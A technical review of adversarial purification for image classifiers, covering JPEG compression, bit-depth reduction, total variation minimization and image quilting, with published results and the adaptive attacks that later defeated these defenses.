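# Cleaning adversarial images before classification: reconstruction, patch assembly, denoising and attenuation

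## Adversarial images and the idea of cleaning them first

Adversarial purification is a family of methods for protecting image classifiers from pictures altered to fool them. A separate step rewrites every incoming picture, altered or not, and the unchanged classifier labels the rewritten version. The first proposals, from around 2016, respond to a weakness in neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had reported that a change too faint for a person to notice can switch the label a network gives to a photograph. In an example from MIT lecture notes, a network labels a picture of a pig as an airliner after some imperceptible noise is added.

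### Classifiers, gradients and attacks

A classifier f takes an image x as a list of numbers. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Image files usually store each number as a brightness level from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these levels to run from 0 to 1, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. The classifier computes a probability for each class and outputs the most probable one.

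The loss L measures how wrong the output is, given the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. During training, a computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker runs nearly the same calculation, but keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The result, ∇ₓL, contains the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases.

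An adversarial image is x′ = x + δ, where the perturbation δ leaves the content the same to a person but makes f(x′) differ from y. "The same to a person" is hard to put in a formula, so researchers instead limit the size of δ to ε, called the perturbation budget. Under the maximum-change limit (written ℓ∞), no pixel value may change by more than ε, so a budget of 4/255 allows a change of at most four brightness levels. Under the Euclidean limit (ℓ2), the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε, which permits a large change at a few pixels if the others hardly change. Budgets under the two limits are on very different scales, since changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 6.1. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a system that fails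 under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest Euclidean change that would produce a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

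*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an explanation that needs only a linear model. If the model's score is the weighted sum w·x, a perturbation δ adds w·δ to it. When no value may change by more than ε, the score rises most if each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is then ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. If every weight has size 0.01, a budget of 4/255 raises the score for the photograph above by about 24. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically change by about 0.06.

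Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits legible, raised the error rate of one kind of network from under 1% to 89.4%.

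Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point that the budget allows. For the maximum-change limit, Π clips each value to within ε of its original, then to the range 0 to 1. For the Euclidean limit, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and Π shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds the limit. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget. A recent setting for attacks on purifiers is 40 steps of 1/255. Older papers use the close variants BIM and I-FGSM.

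Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. However, their evidence came from networks without a preprocessing step that could distort the gradients.

### What a purifier has to do

If g is the cleaning step, or purifier, the whole system computes f(g(x)), and g must meet two requirements. For every δ within the budget, g(x + δ) should be nearly the same as g(x), and g(x) must keep enough of the picture for f to find the right label. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a purifier that turns every input into the same gray square meets the first perfectly and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial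 Images Using Input Transformations*, aimed to remove the perturbation while keeping enough information for a correct label. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, state a more demanding aim, that the purified adversarial image should approximately equal the original clean one.

The purified images g(x + δ) and g(x) can be nearly the same and still get different labels, because the classifier f is sensitive to tiny differences. The purifier therefore works only if the residue g(x + δ) − g(x) is too small to change f's output or points in a direction that has little effect on it. This must hold for every allowed δ, including any that an attacker could find by taking g into account, but the easiest test uses only the δ that fools f by itself.

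In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the first job at each image location for simple filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models (generative networks that gradually turn noise into images). They added random changes of 16/255 to the input and recorded whether the purified output stayed the same, shifted in one direction regardless of the noise, or varied with the noise. Stronger purifiers tended to have fewer locations where the output varied with the noise, which are the locations an attacker can use. These locations were in similar parts of the image even for very different purifiers, and an attack built against one purifier often worked on others.

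Cleaning can lower a classifier's accuracy even on images that haven't been attacked. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed eight compression-based purifiers in front of a standard classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on unaltered pictures ranged from 46.02% to 78.73%, depending on the purifier. Light cleaning preserves the picture but may also preserve the perturbation. *NADD* (2026) describes this problem in diffusion models, which often add only a little noise so that the image stays intact, and are then weak against strong attacks.

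Purifiers differ mainly in how they discard information. Fixed transformations apply a set formula, such as JPEG compression or rounding brightness levels. Trained restoration uses a network that has learned to turn damaged images into clean ones. Patch assembly rebuilds the picture from small blocks of pixels taken from known clean images. Attenuation weakens regions that look tampered with or that seem to determine the classifier's answer. Compression and reconstruction networks convert the picture into a short code, meant to be too short to hold the perturbation, and then decode it. A final group of methods adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a generative model to remove both.

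### The shared premise

All these methods assume that the perturbation is small, easily disrupted and separable from the picture's content, so that a faithful reconstruction will remove it. Guo and colleagues, for example, expect one of their transformations to work because adversarial perturbations "tend to be small and localized", and they expect patch assembly to work because patches from real photographs are unlikely to contain adversarial structures.

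An adversarial perturbation is small by definition when a perturbation budget limits its size. This doesn't apply to adversarial patches, which are visible and confined to one region but can set the pixels there to any value. Describing perturbations as "localized" is more doubtful, since FGSM alters almost the whole image.

Räber and colleagues cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) on brittleness. That paper attributes adversarial images to "non-robust features", patterns in the training data that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person and can be overturned by a slight change. As evidence, the researchers perturbed images toward a wrong class, labeled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network did well on ordinary, correctly labeled test images because it had learned real information about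 the classes from the perturbations.

This supports the brittleness part of the premise but weakens the separability part. If the perturbation consists of patterns that also occur in natural photographs and help to classify them, then a purifier that removes these patterns also removes some of what f relies on, and a purifier trained to reproduce natural photographs is likely to keep them. This may not apply to all adversarial images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of network weights. The premise seems more plausible for the bugs, because they aren't tied to the content of the picture. But the combined system f(g(x)) may have blind spots of its own.

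The approach has remained popular despite these doubts, for practical reasons. The main alternative is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial images. This requires retraining every classifier one wants to protect, and *NADD* notes that the protection is weaker against kinds of attack that were absent from the training. A purifier can in principle be placed in front of any existing classifier, and its designer need not know which attack will come. However, Guo and colleagues got their best results when they also trained the classifier on transformed images.

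### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none, with a range of gray-box attackers in between. A black-box attacker can build adversarial images on a surrogate, a stand-in for the real system, because images made for one network can also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues found that they did so at rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

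Papers on purification use the labels inconsistently, especially "gray-box". Guo and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the classifier's architecture and weights but is unaware of the defense. Räber and colleagues call that attacker black-box. Their gray-box attacker knows about the purifier and can run images through it, but cannot compute gradients through it.

| What the attacker has | Label in Guo and colleagues | Label in Räber and colleagues |
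|---|---|---|
| A separately trained network; no knowledge of the purifier | black-box | no separate label |
| The classifier and its gradients; no knowledge of the purifier | gray-box | black-box |
| The classifier and its gradients; can run the purifier but not differentiate it | not tested | gray-box |
| The classifier and the purifier, with gradients through both | not tested | white-box |

Hoang and colleagues add an even stronger attacker, who also knows the random numbers that a randomized purifier will draw. They admit that this attacker may be unrealistic, but testing against it gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy.

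The distinction between non-adaptive and adaptive attacks matters more than any of these labels. Non-adaptive attacks are computed against the bare classifier f, while adaptive attacks target f(g(x)). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, by an attacker who may use everything known about it. Carlini and colleagues hold that defenders should always assume such an attacker, and they call surviving non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". They borrow the rule from cryptography, where the method is public and only a small, easily replaced key is secret. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image can count as such a key, but defenders must assume the attacker knows the purifier exists.

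### Reading a robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the system labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack. Finding the worst allowed perturbation for every image is intractable for networks of any useful size. Published robust accuracy is therefore measured with one attack and is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbations.

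Räber and colleagues found that the accuracy of one of their compression networks depended heavily on the attack. At a budget of 4/255, it kept 78.84% accuracy under white-box PGD, as if there had been no attack. It kept 48.76% under PGD against the classifier alone, and 0.98% when the attackers ran the real purifier but took their gradients from a second network trained to imitate it, a form of the technique known as BPDA. White-box PGD used the most information about the defence but was the least effective attack because the purifier's own gradients were useless for it, a condition called gradient masking.

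Robust accuracy also depends on how many steps the attack takes. Another of their purifiers scored 36.10% at 4/255 against ten steps of PGD, 23.30% against 50 steps and 19.22% against 400. The perturbation budget matters just as much. With 400 steps, the same purifier scored 36.92% at 2/255 and 1.30% at 16/255. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the budget, the attack and the attacker's knowledge. Even an adaptive test is weak evidence if the attack is poorly fitted to the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses of various kinds, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks of their own.

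## JPEG, bit-depth reduction, total variation and image quilting, 2016 to 2017

Several early purifiers were ordinary image-processing tools. JPEG compression shrinks files, bit-depth reduction limits the number of colors, total variation minimization removes noise from photographs, and image quilting makes new textures from samples of existing ones. Guo and colleagues compared all four on ImageNet in 2017, after other groups had tried JPEG and bit-depth reduction.

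### JPEG compression

JPEG discards detail that people hardly notice, and adversarial perturbations consist of such detail. The encoder separates brightness from color, stores the color at a lower resolution, and divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the 64 values in a block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Finally, it rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 40, a strength of 230 becomes 240 and a strength of 15 becomes 0. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, and lowering the quality setting, which runs from 1 to 100, makes them all larger.

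Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, gave a geometric reason to expect JPEG compression to help. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, and training does little to control how a network behaves on the rest, where they supposed adversarial images lie. Nobody can describe the set of natural images exactly, but ImageNet consists of JPEG files, so its pictures all lie in the larger set of images that JPEG can produce, which they called the JPG subspace. Compressing an adversarial image moves it back into that set. If the perturbation is roughly at right angles to the set, compression should remove it.

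Dziugaite and colleagues tested the idea on OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet, with FGSM perturbations and JPEG compression at quality 75. OverFeat classified 58% of the unaltered images correctly. A perturbation of 1/255 cut this to 23%, and compression brought it back to 48%. At 5/255, compression raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and at 10/255 from 9% to 17%. Even the largest perturbation was barely visible to an untrained eye, so they concluded that JPEG was "far from a solution".

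The size of the rounding steps partly explains this. If every value in a block changes by ε, the root-mean-square change in the strengths of the wave patterns is also about ε. At quality 75, the usual steps for brightness run from 5 to about 60. A change of 1 is therefore usually too small to make a strength round to a different multiple of its step, while a change of 10 is often large enough, especially for the coarse patterns with small steps.

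Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any change of the same size would work as well as JPEG. They recorded the change that JPEG made to each adversarial image, shuffled it across pixel positions, and added the shuffled version instead. Accuracy at 1/255 was 7%, compared with 23% without any treatment, so the benefit depends on the direction of JPEG's changes. This is consistent with the subspace hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The experiment scaled and cropped each picture before attacking it, which generally destroys the original block structure, so even the test images that hadn't been attacked were probably no longer in the JPG subspace. The researchers said they did not yet understand why compression reversed small perturbations.

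The effect of a transformation also depends on the type of attack. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured the destruction rate, which they defined as the share of images restored to the correct label by a transformation, among those classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked. At a budget of 16/255, blur, added noise and JPEG could restore 80% to 90% of the images from iterative attacks, but never all of them. Changes in brightness and contrast restored fewer than 5% for FGSM and for BIM, the basic iterative attack. Images made with single-step FGSM stayed misclassified most often after transformation. The same pattern appeared when the researchers printed the images and photographed them with a phone. They suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtler adjustments, which are easier to disrupt. A high recovery rate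 against iterative attacks is therefore weaker evidence for a defense if the attacker didn't try to make the images survive the transformation.

Compression also creates artifacts that can cause the classifier to make mistakes. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes of objects and animals, and on a set of small images of German traffic signs. Stronger compression at first undid more of the attacks, but beyond a certain point errors rose again. They therefore retrained the network on compressed images, which they called "vaccinating" it. They trained nine networks, one for each quality from 100 to 20 in steps of ten, and had each classify nine compressed versions of the input, for 81 votes in all. On CIFAR-10, this ensemble was 79.57% accurate under an FGSM attack of 0.02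 (about 5/255), compared with 28.97% for the original network. On traffic signs, under an attack of 0.08, it was 73.37% accurate, compared with 41.00%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly in both cases.

In *Shield*, the same group (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to ImageNet. SHIELD compresses each 8 by 8 pixel block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, so that an attacker cannot predict the exact transformation. Four retrained networks then vote on the label. The table gives accuracy in percent for SHIELD and several simpler filters on images attacked without knowledge of the defense. The median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighborhood.

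| Cleaning step | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | I-FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 10.29 | 9.78 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.83 | 74.43 | 74.36 | 55.18 | 45.12 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 67.34 | 62.43 | 55.81 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 71.05 | 70.44 | 70.42 | 60.09 | 51.06 |
| Total variation, weight 30 | 72.82 | 72.34 | 72.37 | 60.70 | 48.18 |
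| SHIELD | 72.11 | 71.85 | 71.88 | 65.63 | 59.29 |

The near-complete recovery in the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool columns is due more to the attacks than to the filters. DeepFool treats the boundary between classes as flat, steps across it, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that, in the setting used here, applies only while the correct class still scores highest. Both attacks therefore leave the image just across the boundary, and their perturbations in this test were more than twenty times smaller than those of I-FGSM. Even JPEG at quality 100, which changes the image very little, raised accuracy under Carlini-Wagner to 74.37%.

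SHIELD's headline claim to eliminate up to 98% of gray-box attacks is based on these two attacks. I-FGSM and FGSM are a harder test, and SHIELD beat every simple filter against both. However, only SHIELD used retrained networks, while the attacks targeted the original network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random compression.

Compressing all 50,000 validation images with JPEG at quality 80 took 107 seconds on a desktop computer, at least 22 times faster than total variation denoising and 14 times faster than the median filter. An earlier version of the system, which used three JPEG quality levels but no retraining or random blocks, came 16th out of more than 100 entries in a 2017 competition on defending against attacks.

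Later work treats the early JPEG results as dependent on an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. Räber and colleagues and *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) both cite Shin and Song, who got around the defense by passing gradients through a differentiable approximation of JPEG. A system also loses the benefit of JPEG, and may be worse off than with no compression, if the attacker perturbs an image after it has been compressed. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied this case, which might arise when a platform compresses every upload, in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, FGSM reduced one network's accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and to 8.5% on compressed ones. The researchers attribute this to compression shrinking the margin by which the correct class wins, although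 some of the difference may be accuracy that compressing such small images would lose even without an attack.

### Bit-depth reduction

Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values themselves. In the version by Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, a value v between 0 and 1 becomes

g(v) = round(v · (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

where b is the number of bits to keep. Three bits leave eight levels, which are 255/7, or about 36.4, brightness levels apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

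If an attacker raises a pixel value by 8, the change vanishes when the old and new values round to the same level, but the rounded value jumps by 36.4 when a rounding threshold lies between them. For pixel values spread evenly over the scale, the change vanishes in about 78% of cases and the jump occurs in the other 22%, so the average change is still 8 (0.22 × 36.4).

This is a serious weakness if the classifier behaves like the linear model described earlier, where many small changes add up. With 150,528 values and weights of size 0.01, a perturbation of 8/255 raises the score by about 47. Rounding to three bits removes most of the individual changes but enlarges the rest, so the total is still about 47 on average. Chance variation in which values cross a threshold would typically alter it by only about 0.2. Rounding does disrupt the perturbation's exact pattern, however, which can matter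 to a real network.

Rounding works much better if the values start far from the thresholds. Nearly all pixels in MNIST digits are black or white, so one bit per pixel is enough to read the digits. With a threshold of 0.5, a change of 0.3 has no effect on values below 0.2 or above 0.8. Xu and colleagues found that one-bit rounding raised accuracy under FGSM from 54% to 92% and under BIM from 9% to 87%, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Rounding failed completely against a Carlini-Wagner variant that changes a few pixels by a large amount, because a pixel turned from black to white stays white. Median filters were better suited to this attack because they discard isolated extreme values.

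On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues rounded pixel values to four bits, which leaves levels 17 apart on the 0–255 scale. Their BIM attack changed each value by at most about 1, so rounding should have removed about 94% of the changes if the values were evenly spread. But accuracy rose only from 0% to 4% under BIM, and from 1% to 5% under FGSM, which made changes of about 2. Four-bit rounding did much better against most of the Carlini-Wagner attacks, with accuracy of up to 84%. These figures come from only 100 starting images per dataset.

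Xu and colleagues' measurements don't all fit their suspicion that FGSM and BIM resist their filters because they make larger changes. A Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the least likely class changed ImageNet values by up to 0.010, compared with 0.004 for BIM, and its changes were also larger in Euclidean length, yet four-bit rounding restored accuracy on its images to 79%. A more likely explanation is that BIM keeps altering the image after the label has changed. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 99.71% under BIM and 81.42% under this Carlini-Wagner attack, so the BIM images were probably much further from the decision boundary.

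JPEG may do better than bit-depth reduction on photographs because it rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of brightness values. The strengths of the fine patterns are usually close to zero, well away from a rounding threshold, so rounding tends to remove a small adversarial change. Brightness values are spread over the whole scale, so many always lie near a threshold, where a small change can make them round to a different value.

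Xu and colleagues used rounding and smoothing to detect attacks, and didn't propose rounding as a defense by itself. They pointed out that an attacker who knew about one-bit rounding could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image would look uniformly gray to a person, but rounding could turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Their system runs the classifier on the original image and on each filtered version. For each filtered version, it adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities predicted for that version and for the original. The sum runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for complete certainty about different classes. If the largest sum exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image.

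The detector's threshold was set to reject no more than 5% of the legitimate images used for tuning. On other ImageNet images, the detector caught 85.94% of successful attacks and wrongly rejected 8.33% of legitimate images. It was weakest against the older attacks, catching 43% of successful FGSM attacks and 64% of successful BIM attacks.

An attack designed for the detector had to fool the classifier while keeping the predictions consistent. On MNIST, it succeeded for 68% of images when the perturbation size was unlimited. Xu and colleagues reported that this fell to 1% at a budget of 0.3, but they clipped the finished perturbations instead of searching for the best attack within the budget. The 1% figure therefore probably overstates the protection. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger attack settings readily got past the combined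 detector with little visible distortion.

### Total variation minimization

Total variation is a measure of how much neighboring pixels differ. Minimizing it while staying close to the input gives a smoother picture, and this has been a standard way to remove noise since the early 1990s. Guo and colleagues added a random element. Their purifier discards about half of the pixel values and reconstructs the simplest image that agrees with the rest, by solving

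min over z of ‖(1 − X) ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here x is the input, z is the reconstruction, X is a random mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays value by value. The first term measures how much z differs from x at the selected positions. TV(z) adds up the lengths of the differences between adjacent rows and between adjacent columns in each color channel, and λ sets how much smoothness matters.

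The formula conflicts with the paper's description, in which the method keeps a value where X equals 1. The factor 1 − X is zero at those positions, so the formula compares the reconstruction with the input only at the values described as discarded. This makes no practical difference in the experiments, because the dropout probability was 0.5 and either reading selects a random half of the values.

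A simpler case shows which details survive. Take a single row of pixels with a wide, flat background and a bump n pixels wide and h levels high. Replace the first term with half the squared error, use every pixel, and let TV be the sum of absolute differences between neighbors. If the reconstructed bump has height k, then the squared-error term is n(h − k)²/2. The bump has two edges, each of height k, so the smoothness term is 2λk. The sum is smallest when

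h − k = 2λ/n

or when k is zero, if the formula would make it negative. The bump therefore shrinks by 2λ/n. With λ = 4 and h = 8, a bump one pixel wide disappears, while one eight pixels wide shrinks by a single level and keeps a height of 7.

Random dropout strengthens the smoothing. If the mask removes four of the eight pixels, only the remaining four counteract the smoothness term, and the bump's height falls to 6. These numbers don't carry over directly to λ = 0.03 in Guo and colleagues' experiments, because their formula measures both terms differently, but the dependence on width is similar.

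The method removes narrow details and keeps broad ones, whether or not an attacker put them there. It mostly erases a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel, along with fine texture such as fur or grass, but mostly keeps one that slightly brightens a broad area. In Guo and colleagues' example images, the perturbation nearly disappears from smooth backgrounds, but the method also changes the busier parts. They expected those changes to do little harm because nobody had chosen them to mislead the classifier.

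### Image quilting

Image quilting keeps none of the original pixels. Efros and Freeman (2001) invented it in *Image Quilting for Texture Synthesis and Transfer* as a graphics tool for extending a small sample of texture, such as rice or brickwork, over a larger area. Their algorithm fills the new image block by block, with each block overlapping its neighbors by a sixth of its width. At each position, it picks at random among the sample blocks whose mismatch with the existing picture in the overlap is close to the smallest found.

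A straight seam between two blocks would be visible, so the algorithm looks for the path through the overlap along which the blocks differ least. For a vertical seam, let e(i, j) be the squared difference between the two blocks at row i and column j. The lowest total cost of a path from the top to that point is

E(i, j) = e(i, j) + min{E(i−1, j−1), E(i−1, j), E(i−1, j+1)}

The smallest value in the bottom row marks the end of the best path. The algorithm traces that path back to the top and cuts along it.

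Guo and colleagues turned this into a purifier by matching the patches to an input image. They randomly selected one million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from unaltered images in the ImageNet training set. For each position in the input, the purifier finds the K stored patches with the most similar pixel values and chooses one of them with equal probability. It joins the patches with a graph-cut method, which also hides the seams by cutting where overlapping patches agree. The output therefore contains only pixels that the attacker never altered. Later purifiers extended this idea with learned dictionaries of patches.

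The attacker still has some influence over which clean patches appear. Suppose the database contains an exact copy of an original 5 by 5 patch and a second patch whose values each differ from the original by 12 levels. An attacker with a budget of 8 can shift every value of the input 8 levels toward the second patch. The input is now 4 levels from the second patch and 8 from the exact copy, so the nearest-neighbor search picks the second patch. Quilting resembles bit-depth reduction, with a million stored patches in place of eight brightness levels, because a small change to the input either leaves the choice of patch the same or replaces the patch entirely.

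The limited choice of patches also damages unaltered pictures. Each patch has 75 color values, so even a million patches cover only a small fraction of the possibilities. Guo and colleagues found that quilting severely reduced the accuracy of a classifier that had not been trained on quilted images.

### The ImageNet experiments

Guo and colleagues tested these purifiers on a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with about 76% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs. They set bit-depth reduction to three bits and JPEG quality to 75. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) still uses these settings as a baseline. Guo and colleagues also tested a cropping defense, which takes 30 random 90-by-90-pixel crops of the image, enlarges each to full size, and averages the predictions.

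The attacks were FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Guo and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation as its Euclidean length divided by that of the image, and tested sizes up to about 0.08. They enlarged the Carlini-Wagner perturbations to reach the chosen size. Das and colleagues later declined to do this in the SHIELD tests, arguing that it violates the attack's optimization objective. Enlarging the perturbations does, however, avoid testing a purifier only on images that barely cross the decision boundary.

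The first experiment placed the purifiers in front of the ordinary ResNet-50 at test time, without retraining the network. The attacks succeeded nearly every time without a purifier. Total variation minimization and quilting raised accuracy to between 30% and 40%, and cropping raised it to between 40% and 60%. Accuracy with quilting was low to begin with but hardly fell as the attacks became stronger. Cropping had an advantage because the network's training had included random crops.

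Guo and colleagues then trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same adversarial images. Every purifier improved greatly. The network trained on quilted images withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks, even at sizes near 0.08. The best results came from combining cropping, total variation minimization and quilting in front of Inception-v4, a different network design. This system correctly classified 75.10% of unaltered images and between 70.37% and 71.52% of images under the four attacks.

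The figure of about 71% depends partly on the change of network. The attacker had computed the adversarial images on the original ResNet-50, so the images had to fool a classifier with different weights and, in the best-scoring case, a different design. Under I-FGSM, quilting with a retrained ResNet-50 gave 65.59%. Adding the other two transformations raised this to 67.03%, and then switching to Inception-v4 raised it to 71.52%, though some of this larger gain reflects Inception-v4's higher accuracy on unaltered images.

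Another experiment computed new attacks on the retrained networks, which removed most of this advantage. The attacker now had the right weights but still didn't know that a purifier would process the images. Accuracy with quilting under I-FGSM fell from 65.59% to 33.22%, so about half of the earlier figure had depended on the attacker using the wrong network. JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak in this setting.

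The table compares the more successful purifiers with ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017. This method trains a classifier on adversarial images computed from several other networks. All figures are accuracies in percent at a perturbation size of 0.06.

| Defense | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
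| Total variation | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

Ensemble adversarial training did best on FGSM, the attack it had trained on, and nearly collapsed under I-FGSM and DeepFool. The purifiers were much more even across attacks, and combining all three raised accuracy under DeepFool to 51.51%. However, attackers facing the adversarially trained network could compute gradients through the entire defense, while those facing the purifiers were unaware of half of it. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this favored their method, but noted that their purifiers did not rely on advance knowledge of the attacks. The networks also differ, and the paper calls the adversarially trained one an Inception-ResNet-v2 in the text but an Inception-v4 in the table's caption. The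 table is good evidence that training on one-step attacks gives poor protection against iterative ones, but it cannot show which defense would better resist an informed attacker.

### The case for randomness and missing gradients

Guo and colleagues nevertheless expected their two favored methods, total variation minimization and quilting, to be hard to attack even for someone who knew about them. They argued that a transformation's strength depends on whether the attacker can build it into the attack. A median filter is probably weak because gradients can pass through it, so an attacker can run the usual attacks on the filter and classifier together. Total variation minimization is difficult to differentiate through because it requires solving an optimization problem for every image. Quilting selects patches from a list, and this discrete choice has no useful gradient.

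Guo and colleagues also argued that randomness should make total variation minimization and quilting stronger than deterministic methods such as JPEG and bit-depth reduction. Total variation minimization draws a new mask each time, and quilting chooses at random among the K nearest patches. An attacker therefore can't tailor the perturbation to a single output, and has to find one that works for most of the outputs the purifier might produce.

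The experiments give little support to the argument about gradients. None of the attackers knew about the transformation, so the difficulty of differentiating through it could not have affected the results. JPEG and bit-depth reduction involve rounding, which has no useful gradient, yet they did poorly against attacks on the retrained networks. Cropping is easy to differentiate once the crops are fixed, and it outperformed quilting against all four attacks in the table.

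Randomness fits the ranking better, since the three stronger methods all had a random component. But they also discard or rearrange much more of the picture than JPEG at quality 75 does, which might explain their advantage equally well. Quilting was also not random in the first two experiments. Guo and colleagues set K to 1, so it always used the nearest patch, and it still withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks after retraining. They used K = 10 in later tests but did not compare the two settings under the same attack. They left attacks designed against their transformations to future work, and early in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke both total variation minimization and quilting with such attacks.

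## Attacks that take the cleaning step into account, 2017 onward

In late 2017 and early 2018, researchers designed attacks that accounted for the purifier, and these removed most of the protection reported for JPEG, rounding, total variation minimization and quilting. The main obstacle was that a purifier that rounds, searches a patch database or draws random numbers doesn't supply a useful gradient, so the attacker has to construct a substitute.

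### Making JPEG differentiable

In 2017, Shin and Song's *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* showed that rounding is the only step of JPEG that blocks the gradient. Separating brightness from color, averaging the color values and applying the cosine transform are all weighted sums, which gradients pass through easily. But a rounded number usually stays the same when its input changes slightly, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, and multiplying by it makes the gradient zero.

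Shin and Song replaced rounding with

r(u) = round(u) + (u − round(u))³

where u is the strength of a wave pattern divided by its rounding step. This function never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125, but its slope, 3(u − round(u))², is zero only at whole numbers. With a step of 40, a strength of 15 gives u = 0.375 and a slope of about 0.42, while a strength of 2 gives u = 0.05 and a slope below 0.01. The gradient therefore steers the attack toward the patterns that a small push can tip over a rounding threshold.

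They tested the attack on a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ten steps of I-FGSM at a budget of 7/255. The attack was targeted, so it succeeded only if the network chose one particular class out of the 999 wrong ones. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Gradient computed through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare classifier | 99.2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
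| JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 64.5 |
| All four versions together | 97.2 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 |

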